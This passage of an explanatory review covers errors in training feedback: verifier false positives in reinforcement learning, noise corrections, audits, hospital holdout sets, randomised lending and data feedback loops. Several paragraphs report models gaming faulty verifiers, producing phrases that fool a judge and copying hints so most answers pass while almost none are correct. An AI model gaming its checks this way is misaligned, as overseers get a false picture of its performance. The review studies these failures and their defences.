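An old correction can therefore make a new model look much better than its predecessor when it is no more accurate. Suppose a verifier always accepts 95% of correct answers, and a developer measures its false-positive rate at 32% on a weak model that is right half the time. The developer then switches to a model that is also right half the time but makes subtler mistakes, 83% of which the verifier accepts. The reported success rate rises from about 64% to 89%. The old correction correctly gives 50% for the first model, but it gives about 90% for the second, which is 40 points too high.

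Gupta and Joshi found no study that had directly measured how far the error rates of verifiers like these drift while a single model trains. They recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.

A more capable verifier may not solve the problem. GPT-4o was a better verifier than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B mainly when the solutions came from weak or middling models. Both missed many errors in solutions from strong models. Newer verifiers presumably catch more errors, but they also have to check solutions from newer models.

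In other fields, people cause the drift. A restaurant owner who learns when auditors visit will clean up for them too, so audits need to be repeated at unpredictable times.

### Correcting the rewards during training

A developer who knows f and J can also correct each reported reward, most simply by replacing it with (reward − f) / J. With the figures from the first audit, a reported success receives 1.14 and a reported failure receives −1.71. On average, true successes then receive 1 and true failures receive 0, as they would with accurate feedback.

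GRPO, the training method described earlier, would undo this correction because it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Researchers therefore apply the correction after that step. Random errors don't change which answers earn more on average, so the correction mainly restores the signal's strength. It also magnifies the noise, which makes training unstable when J is small.

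A second version of the noise correction needs only the false-negative rate. Developers can estimate this rate during training by having a small verifier recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that this version raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers had built a checker to reject correct answers in certain formats. Noise correction produced smaller gains with real verifiers, of 1.2 to 2.8 points in one study and up to 6.7 in another.

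These methods assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is right. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tested the second version on mathematics problems after replacing half of the answer key with wrong answers from a model. The researchers supplied the true error rate, which a developer would normally have to estimate. Neither this correction nor four other methods meant to improve training consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all five remained 3.1 to 7.3 points behind training on correct answers. The correction also did not consistently help on the database questions, where human annotators had made the errors.

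If the key gives 12 as the answer to a problem whose answer is 15, 12 is still the only answer rewarded after the reward is rescaled. The wrong answers in the key were also ones the model already tended to give. When the whole key was wrong, the model earned much higher rewards than it did with a correct key, so anyone monitoring the reward would have thought training was going well.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that researchers have tested almost every remedy against only one kind of error. Nobody had tried these two noise corrections against an exploitable false positive, and only seven of the 58 studies had tested any defence against exploitable errors during training. The results were mixed:

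- Training a judge to reject known trick phrases cut its average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse that false positives had caused in two sets of problems. A fresh search still found phrases that fooled the improved judge 9% to 31% of the time.
- Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. One correct step in ten turned a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse took one in two. Even then, the model kept producing the phrase that fooled the faulty verifier.

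Audit results can also be used directly in training. Moya and colleagues trained a small model to replace the digits in a sequence by a set of rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so the model could earn a reward by copying the hint. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the model's answers passed the verifier, but only 2.2% were correct.

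The researchers then audited accepted answers during training. Their method makes the model less likely to give the answers that the audit finds wrong. It is designed to do this without slowing the rise in the overall acceptance rate, so correct answers have to replace the wrong ones. The model reached 97.2% correct when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

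A partial audit worked so well partly because the wrong answers all came from the same trick, so catching some taught the model to avoid the rest. It also helped that the audits made no errors and that the model could already solve the task some of the time. Correcting a flaw that takes a different form on every problem would probably require many more audits.

Without an audit, a developer may try to guess which labels are wrong. Adam and colleagues, who simulated a hospital where false alarms were recorded as deaths, found that such methods did poorly on errors the model itself had caused. They had more success adjusting training for the model's known false-alarm rate. This slowed the model's decline on the hospital data with little extra overhead, but worked less well on income data.

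Dropping every patient the model had flagged worked even better. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment into clinical practice* (Colacci, 2025) also suggests that removing outcomes the model may have influenced could help when a hospital retrains a deployed model. But the model then learns least about the patients it rates as most at risk.

### Deciding some cases at random

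An audit can show that an entry is correct, but not what would have happened without the system. If doctors treat a patient because of an alert and she stays well, even a perfect auditor can only confirm that she stayed well. To learn how dangerous her condition was, the hospital needs data on similar patients whose doctors saw no alert.

A holdout set provides outcomes that the model's scores haven't influenced. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks of its own, so doctors give it mainly to women with high scores. Like the ward model described earlier, a score retrained on all the hospital's patients would therefore underestimate the danger to high-risk women.

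Under their proposal, the hospital chooses some women at random and does not calculate a score for them. Doctors treat these women according to the best practice available without a score, and the hospital trains the next version on their outcomes alone. It cannot instead use the outcomes of women who had a score but received no aspirin, because their doctors had reasons for not treating them.

Retraining without a holdout can settle on a wrong answer. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If doctors treat in proportion to predicted risk, a retrained score might settle at 30%. Doctors then give her a milder treatment than she needs, which leaves her actual risk at 30%, so the prediction looks perfect.

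The holdout should be just large enough to train a good model, since the women in it go without a useful score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen holdout, total harm need only grow in proportion to the two-thirds power of the population. A health system with eight times as many patients would therefore see about four times the total harm, or half as much per patient. The total harm from a score that stays biased grows in direct proportion to the population, because the score harms patients throughout it.

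They argue on these grounds that omitting a holdout is often unethical. The argument is strongest when ordinary care is good and the score would become inaccurate without a holdout. It is weaker when the system prevents many deaths, because the people in the holdout take on all the risk for an improvement that benefits others. The hospitals that tested Epic's second sepsis model were unwilling to switch off alerts they already relied on. A hospital group that can't install a new system everywhere at once has the easier option of choosing at random which wards get it first.

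Adam and colleagues suggest a milder form of randomisation, in which doctors would record their own opinion of a random fraction of patients before and immediately after seeing the prediction. The hospital could then measure how much the prediction changed their opinions and leave out cases where it seemed unreliable. I.M. Matters (2023), reporting on the simulations by Vaid and colleagues, notes that most proposed remedies depend on knowing when predictions influenced care.

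To correct for selective labels, an organisation has to occasionally accept a randomly chosen case that its model would refuse. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants, then picks 200 of them at random and lends to them. If 60 default, the default rate among all 10,000 would be about 30%, give or take 6 percentage points. The lender could not have learned this from its other records. The test costs the lender its losses on the 60 bad loans, less the interest from the other 140.

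The lender can limit its losses by making these loans small or by choosing more often from applicants just below its threshold. As long as every applicant has some chance of selection and the lender records that chance, it can weight the results to represent all applicants. A fraud team can select payments for checking in the same way. Choosing payments purely at random would be wasteful, because at a fraud rate of 0.2%, a thousand checks would uncover about two frauds.

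Some experiments are unacceptable however useful the results would be. A court can't release a random selection of defendants whom every judge considers dangerous, and a hospital can't withhold ECMO from patients at random when doctors are confident that it would save them. Even a loan can harm a borrower who can't repay it. In such cases the organisation has to accept a range of possible answers or rely on existing differences, such as those between lenient and strict judges.

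Randomisation also does not correct false reports. If inspectors pass filthy kitchens, they will pass them in the holdout too. Reporting may also differ between the groups, since a doctor who sees no sepsis alert may order fewer tests and record fewer cases. The hospital would then need an outcome measured the same way for everyone, such as death within 30 days.

### Waiting, and asking someone with nothing to gain

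An organisation can sometimes get better feedback by waiting. A cardholder finds a strange charge on her statement, or a programmer discovers a flaw in code she accepted last week. Waiting works best when the true outcome eventually becomes visible to someone who will report it. The main drawback is that the model learns from older data, though statistical corrections for delay, like those advertisers use, can partly compensate for this.

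A chatbot company could ask users later whether its advice helped. Someone who gave a thumbs-up to the advice to send an angry message might say a month later that sending it hadn't helped. Her later answer reflects the outcome that matters more closely than the thumbs-up did. But she still doesn't know what would have happened if she had waited, and she may not reply at all.

Missing replies can make the feedback systematically wrong again. Suppose the advice turned out well for 500 users and badly for another 500. If 20% of the first group reply and only 5% of the second, the company receives 100 good reports and 25 bad ones. The success rate then appears to be 80%, when it is actually 50%. The company would learn more by choosing 100 users at random and trying hard to reach all of them than by sending a survey to everyone.

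Who reports an outcome can matter as much as when they report it. In the restaurant example, the head of a district records which kitchens are safe and receives a bonus for safe ones. The department could remove the main reason to exaggerate by assigning the return visits to inspectors from another district who have no bonus at stake. It could also avoid telling those inspectors whether a restaurant had been closed or had received a letter.

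The second step helps even if the new inspectors are careless. Inspectors who don't know which action the department took can't easily favour one, so they will tend to make the same errors after closures as after letters. As with the hurried inspectors, such errors shrink the measured difference between the two actions, but the better one still looks better. The step fails if the inspectors can tell which action it was anyway, for example from a contractor's invoice on the kitchen wall.

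People who give feedback also need to know that an honest answer will not have consequences they want to avoid. On the online marketplace that Filippas and colleagues studied, employers were franker about workers in private than in public, but their private scores began to rise as soon as the platform published averages of them. An independent measure can lose its value in the same way if developers train on it. A company that adds audit results to the reward therefore needs to keep some audits out of training so that it can still check the trained system.

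### When a model's outputs become its own training data

Many organisations can't keep a model's influence out of their records entirely. For example, people post photographs that a model has tagged, and a developer later collects them to train the next model. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) shows when a bias that enters the data this way stays small.

In their model, each round adds m new examples with human labels and k with labels from the current model, and the developer retrains on everything collected so far. Suppose that training on any such dataset produces a model whose bias differs from that of the data by at most δ. For example, if 70% of the people in a set of photographs are labelled as women and the model labels 72% of them as women, the difference is 2 points. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the model's bias relative to the original human labels then never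 exceeds

(m + k) / m × δ

The long-run limit follows from assuming that the model's bias settles at b. A share k / (m + k) of the data then carries that bias, and the human labels carry none. The model adds at most δ to the bias of its data, so b is at most b × k / (m + k) + δ, and solving for b gives the formula. A difference of 1 point can grow to at most 5 points if four fifths of the new labels come from the model, and to at most 2 if half do. Without any new human labels, the formula sets no limit.

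Whether δ is small depends partly on how the model chooses its answers. For example, two thirds of the hospital staff in a set of photographs might be nurses, with nothing to distinguish them from the doctors. A model that always gives the most likely answer will label everyone a nurse, so the next dataset will contain too many nurse labels. A model that answers "nurse" at random two thirds of the time preserves the proportion, but it labels only 56% of individuals correctly, compared with 67% for the first model.

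Three experiments show how reliable the bound is. In the first, half of the images were of dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of images it labelled as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points, well within the bound. The model had also become more accurate overall, because it had ten times as much data.

The second used photographs of activities in which about 70% of the people were labelled as women. The initial model already labelled 90% as women, so δ was about 20 points and the bound exceeded 100%, which made it useless. After 16 rounds the model labelled 97% as women, and it still labelled 95% as women even when half of the new labels came from people.

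In the third, a small language model completed sentences. When it searched for the most probable text, the average number of quotation marks in its completions rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the bound. Taori and Hashimoto think this happened because such a model isn't guaranteed to reproduce the patterns in its data, and because searching for the most probable text makes this problem worse. When the model chose its words partly at random, the number rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

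A developer can therefore limit this kind of amplification by continuing to collect human labels and checking how closely each new model reproduces the proportions in its data. But the proof assumes that the model does not affect which cases arise and that new human labels are as good as the original ones. The proof only limits how far a model can drift from the human labels, so if people were already recording unsafe kitchens as safe, a model could stay well within the bound and still be wrong about which kitchens are safe.
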